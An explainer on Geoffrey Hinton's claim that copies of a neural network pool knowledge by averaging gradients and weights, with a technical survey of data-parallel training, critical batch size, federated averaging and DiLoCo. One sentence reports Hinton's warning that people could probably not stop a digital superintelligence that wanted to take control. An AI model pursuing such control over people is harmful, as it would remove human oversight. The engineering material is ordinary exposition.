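# How copies of an AI model pool what they learn by averaging gradients and weights

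## What is the claim that copies of a model can pool what they learn?

Copies of the same neural network can learn from different data at the same time and then combine what they have learned by averaging numbers. Companies train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. Many groups of processors each hold a copy of the network and work through a different share of the text. At short intervals, the groups average the changes they have calculated separately, and every group applies that average to its copy. By contrast, people can only explain or show what they have learned, and others then have to learn it for themselves.

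Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He uses this contrast to argue that digital intelligence may be a better form of intelligence than ours. The engineering half of his argument is fairly easy to check, but the half about minds is much harder and relies on several technical terms.

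### The terms

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The connection strengths, called *weights* or parameters, hold everything the network has learned. A single act of learning changes them only slightly. In *Godfather of AI* (2025), The Singju Post's transcript of his interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton describes a neuron that used to give another neuron 2.4 "votes" for switching on and now gives it 2.5.

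In February 2026, Hinton explained on the podcast *StarTalk* how a network finds out which weights to change (this transcript is also from The Singju Post). His example is a network that has to recognise a picture of a bird. It starts with random weights, so its outputs for "bird", "cat" and "politician" are all about equally faint. One could raise a single weight slightly, keep the change if "bird" gets stronger, and move on to the next weight. With a billion weights, each needing many changes, that would take practically for ever. Backpropagation, which Hinton helped to establish in the 1980s, uses calculus instead. It carries the output error backwards through the layers to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight, for all the weights at once.

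The *loss* is a single number that measures the network's error. The *gradient*, computed by backpropagation, lists how strongly and in which direction a small change to each weight would change the loss. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many times with new data.

A language model is trained on text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Hinton's lecture at Queen's University in Canada, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the lecture, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). The loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

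Probabilities also let us measure information. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A word that the listener gave a 1 in 64 chance carries six bits, because it takes six halvings to get from 64 possibilities to one. Words that everyone expects carry almost no information. In Hinton's example, the listener learns very little from "chips" in "fish and chips", whereas "fish and cucumber" makes the listener wonder why anyone would say that.

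A *model copy* is a running instance of a network with exactly the same structure and weights as the other copies. How copies can help one another depends on whether they are in training or in use. The weights change during training, but developers ordinarily fix them when they release a model. The copies that then answer users differ only in their activity, the numbers that pass through the network during a particular conversation. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview on the company Sana's podcast, Hinton also distinguishes fast changes in activity from slow changes in weights, and he counts the slow ones as long-term learning. His argument concerns weights, so it applies primarily to copies in training.

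### The argument

Hinton states the claim most compactly in the abstract of *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a talk he gave at MIT in November 2023. The abstract starts from the fact that two digital computers running the same program on the same numbers get the same result. This requires high energy use and very precise manufacture, but it means that a network's weights work identically on any suitable machine.

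One can therefore start thousands of copies and give each different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change to learn from its data. Because any given weight does the same job in every copy, the copies can average their proposed changes and all apply the result. Every copy then benefits from data it never processed. On the podcast *Big Technology* in June 2026, Hinton said that each copy decides how it would like to update its weights, and then they all change by the average of what everybody wants. He called this "very democratic" in the passage that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* reproduces.

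Brains cannot do this, because one person's neurons work slightly differently from another's and are connected differently. Even a complete read-out of one person's connection strengths would be useless to someone else, so people have to share knowledge through language instead. A speaker produces sentences, and the listener's brain adjusts until the listener would have been inclined to say something similar. Hinton considers this a form of *distillation*, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). He calls education "a slow and painful process" and concludes that big digital systems can probably take in knowledge far more effectively than brains can.

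In a thought experiment from the Queen's lecture, a thousand students each take a different course at a university. They share weights the whole time, and after a few years every student knows the content of all thousand courses.

The MIT abstract also says that digital machines can use backpropagation, which in Hinton's judgment scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. This advantage doesn't depend on sharing, so it would remain even if the advantage from sharing turned out to be small. But when asked on *StarTalk* whether AIs learn better than people, Hinton replied that the two are solving slightly different problems. A large model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than any person, so it has to fit a lot of experience into few connections. A person has about a hundred trillion connections but lives for only two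 or three billion seconds, and has to learn as much as possible from each experience. A digital system could therefore know far more than a person and still learn less from each page it reads.

### Mortal computation

Before he began to warn about AI, Hinton looked for a way to run large language models on analog hardware, using something like the 30 watts of a brain instead of a megawatt. He told Sana that he worked on this in his last couple of years at Google. He never made it work, but the attempt gave him a new appreciation of digital computers.

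Analog hardware computes directly with physical quantities. A digital chip multiplies two numbers through a long series of operations on ones and zeros. An analog circuit can represent one number as a voltage and the other as a conductance, which is how easily a component lets current through, and the charge that flows gives the product. According to Stellar Moments' account of the Queen's lecture, this needs roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication. The drawback is that no two analog components behave quite alike. A learning procedure can make use of this by fitting the weights to the quirks of one device, but those weights are useless on any other device, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Hinton calls this *mortal computation* and thinks that brains work this way. A digital network is immortal because, even if every machine running it is destroyed, loading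 the stored weights onto new machines restores the same network.

Hinton sees a trade-off. Mortal hardware uses little energy and is cheap to make, since brains grow while advanced chips need very precise factories. Digital hardware uses more energy and costs more to make, but what it learns can be preserved and shared. Which is better depends partly on the price of power. According to the website justunsix's notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025 (*Frontiers of AI*), Hinton concluded that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

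### From 2023 to 2026

Within days of the news that he was leaving Google, Hinton said without qualification at the EmTech Digital conference in early May 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." He contrasted this with how long and painful it is to get another person to understand quantum mechanics, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because it covers copies in use as well as copies in training, and a released copy with fixed weights has learned nothing that it could pass on.

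On 25 May 2023 Hinton gave a lecture in Cambridge titled "Two Paths to Intelligence". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's blurb, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), already contains the whole argument, including mortal computation and the averaging of weight changes, and much of it reappears word for word in the MIT abstract six months later. In the MIT abstract, Hinton adds that sharing "is why" a chatbot such as GPT-4 can acquire thousands of times as much knowledge as a single human being, and warns that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

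He used the MIT title again for the University of Oxford's Romanes Lecture in February 2024 and for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture on 2 June 2025. In the Bristol lecture he made a more modest claim, that sharing is "one reason" chatbots know so much. This is easier to defend, because the amount of text and computing power used is another obvious explanation.

Geoffrey Hinton stated the conclusion most strongly during Nobel week in Stockholm in December 2024. In a question session, he recalled realising that AI systems are so much better at sharing that digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence than us", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024). He said this was what had worried him so much. He told the same story on *Big Technology* in June 2026. In CEOInterviews'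 *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had always believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, and then suddenly saw that digital systems already had something much better than our brains.

### The figures

Hinton attaches numbers to the contrast, and they vary from one occasion to the next.

| Occasion | Between copies | Between people | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
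| Bristol lecture, June 2025 (University of Bristol) | no figure | no figure | "millions of times" |
| *The Diary of a CEO*, June 2025 (The Singju Post) | a trillion weights averaged; trillions of bits a second | about 100 bits a sentence; about 10 bits a second | "billions of times" |
| Hobart lecture, January 2026 (Stellar Moments) | a billion bits | about 100 bits a sentence | ten million times |
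| Queen's lecture, January 2026 (Stellar Moments) | no figure | about 100 bits a sentence; about 6 bits a word | "billions of times" |
| *Big Technology*, June 2026 (CEOInterviews) | of the order of a trillion bits per exchange | no figure | no figure |

Hinton's figure for humans hardly changes, so the gap between "millions" and "billions" comes from his figure for digital models. A trillion bits divided by a hundred is ten billion, while the billion bits of the Hobart lecture give ten million. The transcript of the *Diary of a CEO* interview has "billions of times better than us at sharing information", and the Bristol abstract, which appeared in the same month, has "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". Hinton sometimes compares a single exchange with a single sentence and sometimes compares bits per second. The speeds he gave in June 2025 would make the ratio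 more than a hundred billion, which is higher than he claimed.

These are order-of-magnitude figures for a general audience, and the human channel would still look very narrow if they were off by a factor of a thousand either way. The larger uncertainty is that the two figures measure different things. A hundred bits is an estimate of how much a sentence tells a listener, while a trillion bits is the size of the message when copies exchange weights, not the amount of new knowledge in it.

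### Two conditions

Most of Hinton's short statements leave out the conditions averaging needs to work, but he gives them in the Sana interview. The digital systems start with the same weights (the machine-made transcript has "the same way"), each does "a tiny bit of learning", and then they share their weights again. The copies must therefore begin identical and must not learn much on their own before the next exchange.

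He says much the same in the *Diary of a CEO* interview, where the copies look at different parts of the internet and keep syncing so that their weights stay the same. This also explains why he sometimes speaks of averaging "weights" and sometimes "weight changes". If all copies start from the same weights, averaging either gives the same result. If they don't, averaging the weights mixes numbers that may never have had the same meaning.

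The thousand students end up knowing all thousand courses because they share what they learn throughout their studies. If each studied alone for three years and they averaged their weights only at the end, they would violate the condition that they learn only a little between exchanges, and Hinton's account does not imply that the resulting student would know all thousand courses.

### What needs testing

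Hinton's argument runs together several claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

1. Copies that learn from different data and average after every small step learn about as much as a single network would from all the data.
2. Copies can also train apart for some time before they average, though there is some point at which this stops working.
3. Copies that have specialised in different subjects can become one network that has mastered all of them.
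4. Averaging works only if the copies began with the same weights.
5. A person can pass on no more than about a hundred bits in a sentence, or about ten bits a second.
6. The trillion or so bits that copies exchange consist largely of knowledge, so that the ratio between message sizes is also a ratio between amounts learned.
7. Imitating another system's outputs is a far worse way to acquire its knowledge than sharing its weights, for networks as well as for people.
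8. The AI systems that people use today pool what they learn, and this is a main reason why they know so much more than any one person.
9. A system that can share in this way is a better learner than a brain, even though the brain has far more connections and gets by on far less experience.

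## How do copies learn together by averaging gradients?

Hinton's easiest claim to check is that copies which average their gradients after every small step learn about as much as one network would from all the data. Engineers call this method *data-parallel training*. The claim follows from simple algebra for a single step, but testing it over a whole training run takes experiments. These show that adding copies speeds up learning almost in proportion at first, but eventually hardly at all.

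### One step

At each step, the training program picks a set of examples, called a *batch*, and divides it among the identical copies. Each copy computes the average gradient over its own examples but doesn't change its weights yet. The machines then average these gradients entry by entry, and every copy subtracts the same small multiple of the result from its weights, so the copies are still identical when the next step begins.

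For k copies with gradients g₁, g₂, … gₖ, the update is:

new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Here η (eta) is the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move.

Suppose each of k copies has n examples. Each copy's gradient is the sum of its n single-example gradients, divided by n. Averaging the k copies' gradients gives the sum of all kn single-example gradients, divided by kn, which is exactly what one network would compute from the entire batch. This requires every copy to have the same number of examples. If one copy had 10 examples and another had 1,000, a plain average would give each of the 10 a hundred times as much influence as each of the 1,000, so the program would have to weight each copy's gradient by its number of examples.

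Developers mostly train language models with update rules such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each weight. The equality still holds, because the running averages depend only on gradients that the machines have already averaged.

### Two copies and one weight

The smallest case is a network with a single weight w that outputs wx. The loss on an example is ½(wx − y)², where y is the target, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Two copies start at w = 0. One receives the example x = 1, y = 2, and the other receives x = 1, y = 4. Their gradients are −2 and −4, which average to −3. With a learning rate of 0.5, both copies move to w = 1.5. A single network that processed both examples together would also compute an average gradient of −3 and move to w = 1.5.

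On its own, the copy with y = 2 would have moved its weight only to 1. The weight reached 1.5 because of an example that copy never processed, which is the effect Hinton describes. If the copies repeat the step with the same two examples, the weight goes to 2.25, then 2.625, and on towards 3, the value that fits both examples best.

A network that took the two examples one after the other would move to 1 and then to 2.5, which is further than the averaged result of 1.5 because it made two steps. So two copies that average are equivalent to one learner with a batch twice as large, but not to one that takes twice as many steps. To make up for this, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, multiply the learning rate by k when the batch grows k-fold. If the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step that is k times as long should land in nearly the same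 place. In the toy example with a learning rate of 0.01, two steps in a row give w = 0.0598, and one averaged step at 0.02 gives 0.06. Goyal and colleagues warn that the assumption fails early in training, when the weights change quickly, so they raise the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data.

### Where the equality is not exact

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of many rounded numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. As a result, the weights of a group of copies gradually become a little different from those of a single large learner. The copies' weights still match one another, provided all the copies receive the same rounded average.

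A larger discrepancy arises when the loss on one example depends on the other examples in the batch. Batch normalisation, a technique common in image networks, rescales each neuron's activity by the mean and variance over the local batch, so the result for one photograph depends on which other photographs share its machine. Goyal and colleagues kept 32 images on every graphics chip (GPU) however many chips they used, because changing that number would change the loss that the network is learning to reduce. Most language models normalise within a single example and avoid this problem. It returns in another form in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Their training usually includes a penalty for using the sub-networks unevenly, and evenness is a property of a batch. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use a penalty computed over the global batch,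 as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) mention in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*

### How machines compute the average

The obvious way to average gradients is to send them all to one central machine, which adds them up and returns the result. That machine's network link has to carry the traffic for every copy, which *How to scale distributed deep learning?* (2016) identifies as the main weakness of central servers.

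The usual alternative is *all-reduce*, in which every machine starts with its own list of numbers and finishes with the sum of all the lists. Dividing by the number of copies turns the sum into an average. One way to compute the sum is to arrange the machines in a ring. With four machines, each cuts its list into four pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the result on. After three rounds, each machine holds the finished total for a different quarter of the list. Three more rounds carry the finished quarters to every machine. However many machines there are, each sends less than two full lists, so no single link becomes the bottleneck.

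*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes current practice on NVIDIA hardware, where the algorithm for summing gradients is typically a ring or a tree. In one common arrangement, each machine collects the summed gradients for its portion of the weights, updates that portion, and sends the new weights to the others. This happens separately for each layer, so one training step typically involves hundreds of these operations. Machines can also exchange gradients while they compute. Goyal and colleagues started averaging a layer's gradient as soon as it was ready, while backpropagation continued with the next layer.

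At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of a model with a trillion weights is 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 billion bits a second needs 40 seconds to send it once, and averaging it around a ring of many machines would take nearly 80 seconds. Even at 40 seconds a step, a run of 100,000 steps would spend 46 days just sending gradients.

In practice, a large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is spread over many chips whose links share the traffic. If a copy occupies 1,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit link, then each chip exchanges only a thousandth of the gradient, and the exchange takes 0.04 seconds instead of 40. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its small open models, describes training the 7-billion-weight model on 16 groups of 256 chips. Each copy took up 16 chips, so each group held 16 copies, for 256 in all. The 2-billion-weight model needed only one chip per copy,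 so its 512 chips held 512 copies. Developers can cut the traffic further by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often.

### From 2012 to the largest runs today

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes an early Google system in which the copies could have different weights. A group of machines called a parameter server stored the weights. Each copy fetched the current weights, computed a gradient on its own data, sent it in and carried on without waiting for the others. By the time a gradient arrived, other copies had usually changed the weights, so it was slightly out of date. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was little theory to show this was safe, but it worked well, especially when they trained a single copy for a while before adding the rest. Their cluster trained a speech network with 42 million weights in less than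 a tenth of the time a GPU needed, and the fastest method they compared used 200 copies. They also trained an image network with 1.7 billion weights this way.

*Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016) argued that copies should wait for each other before updating the weights. Every copy then computes its gradient from the same weights, so the update is a true large-batch step with no outdated gradients. Because one slow machine holds up all the others, the paper proposed running a few spare copies, using the first gradients to arrive and discarding the rest. A year later, Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, in one hour on 256 GPUs with batches of 8,192 images. It was as accurate as when trained on 8 GPUs with batches of 256, which took 29 hours.

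Google still trains its largest models synchronously. According to its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company trained that model family with synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one datacentre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93% of the system's throughput still went into useful progress. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's software for exchanging data across clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs and evaluates it on the Llama 4 model.

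Hinton's argument assumes that digital machines compute identical results. At this scale engineers have to work to keep that true, because a faulty chip sometimes produces a wrong number without an error message. The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), estimated that these silent errors would affect training every week or two.

### Why more copies bring diminishing returns

A gradient computed from a few examples is only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging cancels some of the noise. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) starts from the fact that the variance of the average is proportional to 1/B, where B is the number of examples in the batch. While the estimate is mostly noise, doubling the number of copies improves it a lot. Once it is accurate, two different batches give almost the same gradient, so further copies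 add little.

The *gradient noise scale* is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, divided by the square of the true gradient. In the one-weight network, suppose half of all examples have y = 2 and half have y = 4, always with x = 1. At w = 0 the gradients are −2 and −4, so the mean is −3, the variance is 1 and the noise scale is 1/9. Any single example gives a gradient with the right sign. At w = 2.9 the gradients are 0.9 and −1.1. The variance is still 1, but the mean is only −0.1, so the noise scale is 100. Half of the examples now give a gradient with the wrong sign, and many must be averaged to find the small correction that remains. Real networks follow the same pattern, so large batches become more useful as training goes on.

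From this reasoning McCandlish and colleagues derived a relation between batch size and the number of steps S needed to reach a chosen loss:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

S_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and B_crit is the *critical batch size*. The number of examples processed is B times S, so the relation also gives how much data is needed.

| Batch size | Steps needed | Examples processed |
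|---|---|---|
| a tenth of B_crit | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |
| B_crit | 2 times the minimum | 2 times the minimum |
| ten times B_crit | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |

If each copy processes a fixed number of examples per step, moving down one row means using ten times as many copies. The first tenfold increase shortens training by a factor of 5.5, and the second by a factor of only 1.8.

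McCandlish and colleagues admit to "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation, but the curve fitted most of their training runs well. Averaged over training, the critical batch size ranged from about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits to, by their estimate, more than 8 million frames for the five-a-side video game Dota 2. It was about 15,000 images for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and about 100,000 tokens for a small language model. They suggest that harder tasks allow more copies because the examples are more diverse, so the network learns something different from each one.

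Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a larger scale and with fewer assumptions in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They trained 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of model, data and training algorithm, and tuned the learning rate and similar settings separately for each batch size. In every case, doubling the batch at first halved the number of training steps needed, then saved less and less, and finally saved nothing. Contrary to earlier reports, they found no evidence that larger batches necessarily make the finished network worse, and they traced much of the disagreement to poor tuning and unequal training budgets. Large batches did sometimes need extra care. For example, with more than 16,384 images per batch, ResNet-50 missed its target error on ImageNet until they added a technique to reduce overfitting.

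These experiments support Hinton's claim when the batch is below the critical size. In that range, a group of copies learns nearly as much from each example as a single learner using small batches, and does so in much less time. Far above the critical size, most of the examples the copies process add almost nothing to what they learn.

### Newer measurements on language models

The language model of 2018 was tiny by current standards. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that does not raise the loss, on two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They took saved versions from different points in training and continued each one for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each.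 At that level, thousands of copies could each read a different document at every step without much waste, which fits Hinton's picture. A run that began with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size rose needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

Other developers also increase the batch size during training. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Meta raised it from 4 to 8 to 16 million tokens for Llama 3, and that it rose from 16 to 128 million for MiniMax-01.

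The simple theory is less accurate in this setting. Merrill and colleagues found that its estimate of the critical batch size, the gradient noise scale, was too low by several orders of magnitude. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained their models with Adam. It also assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

Zhou and colleagues found that when the learning rate stays constant for most of training, as many developers now keep it, the loss curves for different batch sizes cross. Small batches need less data to reach a moderate loss, but larger ones need less to reach a low loss, and a batch that is too small never reaches it. This contradicts the formula, which implies that a larger batch always uses more data. The one-weight network shows how the curves can cross. With a constant learning rate of 0.5 and one random example at a time, a weight at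 the ideal value of 3 jumps to 2.5 or 3.5, while two copies that average the gradients from y = 2 and y = 4 stay at 3. More copies can therefore reach a loss that fewer copies could reach only by taking smaller steps.

The limit also depends on the training method. Results collected in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) indicate that Muon, a newer update rule, stays efficient at larger batches than AdamW, a common variant of Adam. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Qwen3 model this way on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. With 64 to 1,024 problems per batch, the model learned about equally well from the same number of answers, but at 2,048 and 4,096 it no longer did. Noise inflates the measured size of the gradient.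 Up to 1,024 problems, that size shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as it should if noise dominates, and at the largest batches it shrank more slowly.

Copies also need enough different material to learn from. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies training on the same text repeatedly when developers run out of new text. A model of 1.5 billion weights, trained on a pool of a billion tokens, could reach a lower loss with a smaller batch on fewer GPUs than with a larger batch on more GPUs, even under a time limit.

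When there is plenty of new text, more data justifies more copies. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs, and in that formula the best batch size grows roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.57. Ten times as much text then calls for a batch about 3.7 times as large and about 2.7 times as many steps, which have to run one after another.

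## How long can copies train apart before they average their weights?

Gradient averaging keeps the copies identical, but at every step they have to exchange a list of numbers as long as the model itself. If they instead train separately and average their weights every 100 steps, they exchange a list of that length 100 times less often. Engineers call this *local training*. Local training is not equivalent to training one copy on a large batch, so only experiments can show how long the copies can go without an exchange. Language models trained with 30 to 500 steps between exchanges have lost a little quality. The loss grows with the number of copies and has so far mostly shrunk as models get larger.

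### Why copies drift

After a single step from common weights, averaging the copies' gradients gives the same result as averaging their weights, because each copy has subtracted its step from the same numbers. If they take a second step before averaging, each copy computes its gradient at weights no other copy has, and the copies begin to *drift*.

Drift does no harm in some simple cases. In the earlier one-weight network, copy A had the example x = 1, y = 2 and copy B had x = 1, y = 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, two steps without averaging take copy A's weight from 0 to 1.5 and copy B's from 0 to 3. The average is 2.25, the same as when they averaged after every step, because both losses have the same curvature.

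If copy B instead has the example x = 2, y = 8, then w = 2 fits copy A's example and w = 4 fits copy B's. The weight with the lowest average loss is 3.6, which is closer to 4 because copy B's loss has four times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, both methods reach 0.9 after one step. After two steps, gradient averaging gives 1.575 and local training gives 1.47. If each copy trains until it fits its own example, the copies end at 2 and 4, which average to 3. Further rounds don't help, because the copies go from 3 back to 2 and 4.

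Smaller steps reduce the difference between the two methods. At a learning rate of 0.01, they differ by 0.6% after two steps instead of 7%. Copies also drift apart less when their data are more similar, and copies with the same example would not drift at all. Adam adds another source of drift, because each copy builds its running averages from only its own gradients.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed local training as a way to learn from data on people's phones without collecting the data. Phones have fairly fast processors and slow, intermittent connections, so it pays to compute more and send less. Their algorithm, *federated averaging*, repeats four steps:

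1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones.
2. Each phone makes several passes through its own data in small batches, changing its weights after each batch.
3. Each phone sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages them, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples.

In one test, 100 simulated phones each held 600 images of handwritten digits, and ten took part in each round. A small image network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the phones averaged their gradients each round. It needed 20 rounds when each phone took 300 training steps on its own before the phones averaged their weights. Raising that to 1,200 steps reduced the number of rounds only to 18.

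These phones held random samples of the images. McMahan and colleagues then sorted the images so that most phones had only two of the ten digits. The best setting now needed 173 rounds, against 483 for exchanging gradients, a much smaller saving than with random samples. One setting with five separate steps per round needed 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as exchanging gradients.

Uneven data do not always make local training less useful. McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each simulated phone holding the lines of one speaking role. Local training cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41. When they shuffled the lines among the phones, it cut the number only from 2,488 to 192. They suspect that long local training was especially useful because some roles had many lines.

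The same Shakespeare network stopped improving or got worse when the phones made very many passes over their own data between exchanges. In the extreme case, the copies average their weights only once, at the end of training. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for losses with only one valley, the averaged model can be no better than what one participant learns alone.

### DiLoCo

The networks in those tests had at most about five million weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) adapted federated averaging to language models in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication".

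The copies start from common weights, and each trains on its own share of the text for H steps, usually 500. For these steps they use AdamW, the *inner optimiser*. Each copy then subtracts the weights it has reached from the weights it started with, and the machines average these differences. Federated averaging would simply subtract the average difference Δ from the old common weights. DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and passes it to an *outer optimiser*:

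new v = 0.9 × v + Δ

new w = w − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new v)

The quantity v, called momentum, carries over most of what previous rounds contributed. If Δ were the same in every round, v would grow towards ten times Δ, but changes that point in different directions in different rounds largely cancel. Douillard and colleagues also tried the plain average and Adam as outer methods, and both did poorly. So Hinton's description, in which the copies all adopt the average, fits gradient averaging better than it fits the most successful form of local training.

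In the main experiment, a language model with 150 million weights first trained alone for 24,000 steps. Eight copies of it then trained for another 64,000 steps, exchanging their weight changes every 500 steps. The table reports the loss as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely ones.

| Method | Text processed | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
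|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Gradient averaging, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight copies | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One learner, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than gradient averaging with 1/500th as many exchanges. A single copy that did all the steps in sequence learned more from the same text but took eight times as long.

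Douillard and colleagues varied the interval between exchanges from 50 to 2,000 steps. More frequent exchanges generally gave a better model, but exchanging more often than every 500 steps helped little. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut traffic to a twentieth and raised perplexity by 2.9%. When each copy randomly missed half of its exchanges, perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

These figures help quantify Hinton's condition that the copies do only "a tiny bit of learning" before they share. An interval of 500 steps is a little under 1% of the 64,000-step run. For students on a three-year degree, the equivalent would be sharing their weights every eight or nine days.

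Going from eight copies to 64 barely improved the model. Perplexity was 16.23 with one copy, 15.18 with four, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Every copy took the same number of steps, so 64 copies processed eight times as much text as eight did. A model with 150 million weights can do better, because the single learner in the last row of the table reached 14.72 on an eighth as much text as the 64 copies used. Most of what the extra copies learned was therefore either redundant or lost in the averaging.

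In most of these runs, Douillard and colleagues sorted the text by similarity so that each copy trained on a different kind. Copies trained on shuffled text learned faster at first, but both versions ended up about equally good. This is encouraging for dividing text among copies. However, these copies still exchanged their weight changes 128 times, which is a much easier case than merging specialists that have never shared anything.

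### More copies and larger models

The largest model in those experiments had 400 million weights. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 10 billion weights and made the comparison stricter. The total amount of text depended only on the size of the model, so with more copies, each copy trained on less text. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, except for the two largest models, where they predicted the best settings from the smaller ones. The copies exchanged their weight changes every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with gradient averaging.

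| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Language models improve slowly as they grow, so a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in size. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their ordinary runs, loss is proportional to the model's size to the power −0.095. On that curve, the 1.1% penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion weights leaves them with the loss of an ordinary model about 11% smaller. That model would have needed roughly a fifth less computing, since it would also have trained on less text. By the same reckoning, eight copies of the smallest model wasted more than half of their computing, and four copies of the 10-billion-weight model wasted about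 6%.

The penalty clearly shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion weights. Beyond that the trend is less clear, because the penalty for four copies is 0.3% at both 2.4 and 10 billion. The predicted settings for the largest model may have been slightly off, or the improvement may be levelling out.

Pooling also doesn't explain all of DiLoCo's success. Charles and colleagues trained a single copy, which has nothing to pool, and applied the outer optimiser to its own progress every 30 steps. It beat ordinary training at every size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion weights. This single copy is a better baseline for measuring the harm from drift, because it uses the outer optimiser but has no other copies to drift from. At 2.4 billion weights, eight copies did 1.5% worse than this baseline, compared with 1.1% worse than ordinary training. At 10 billion, two copies matched the baseline exactly.

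Charles and colleagues also tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Exchanging after every step worked worst. Beyond one step, loss rose as the interval grew, but less so for larger models. Douillard and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that copies of larger models interfere less with one another when their weights are averaged, but these experiments didn't test that explanation directly.

Local training also works better with very large batches. When Charles and colleagues increased the total batch size, ordinary training got worse quickly, while DiLoCo got worse much less. That may be why DiLoCo did better in 2023, when the rival method had to use a batch eight times the normal size.

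### Smaller messages

DiLoCo's exchanges are rare, but each one involves every weight at once, and the copies stop training until it finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. The copies send three layers at a time, covering each layer about once every 100 steps, and keep training while a message is in transit. They also round each number they send to four bits, enough for its sign and a rough power of two.

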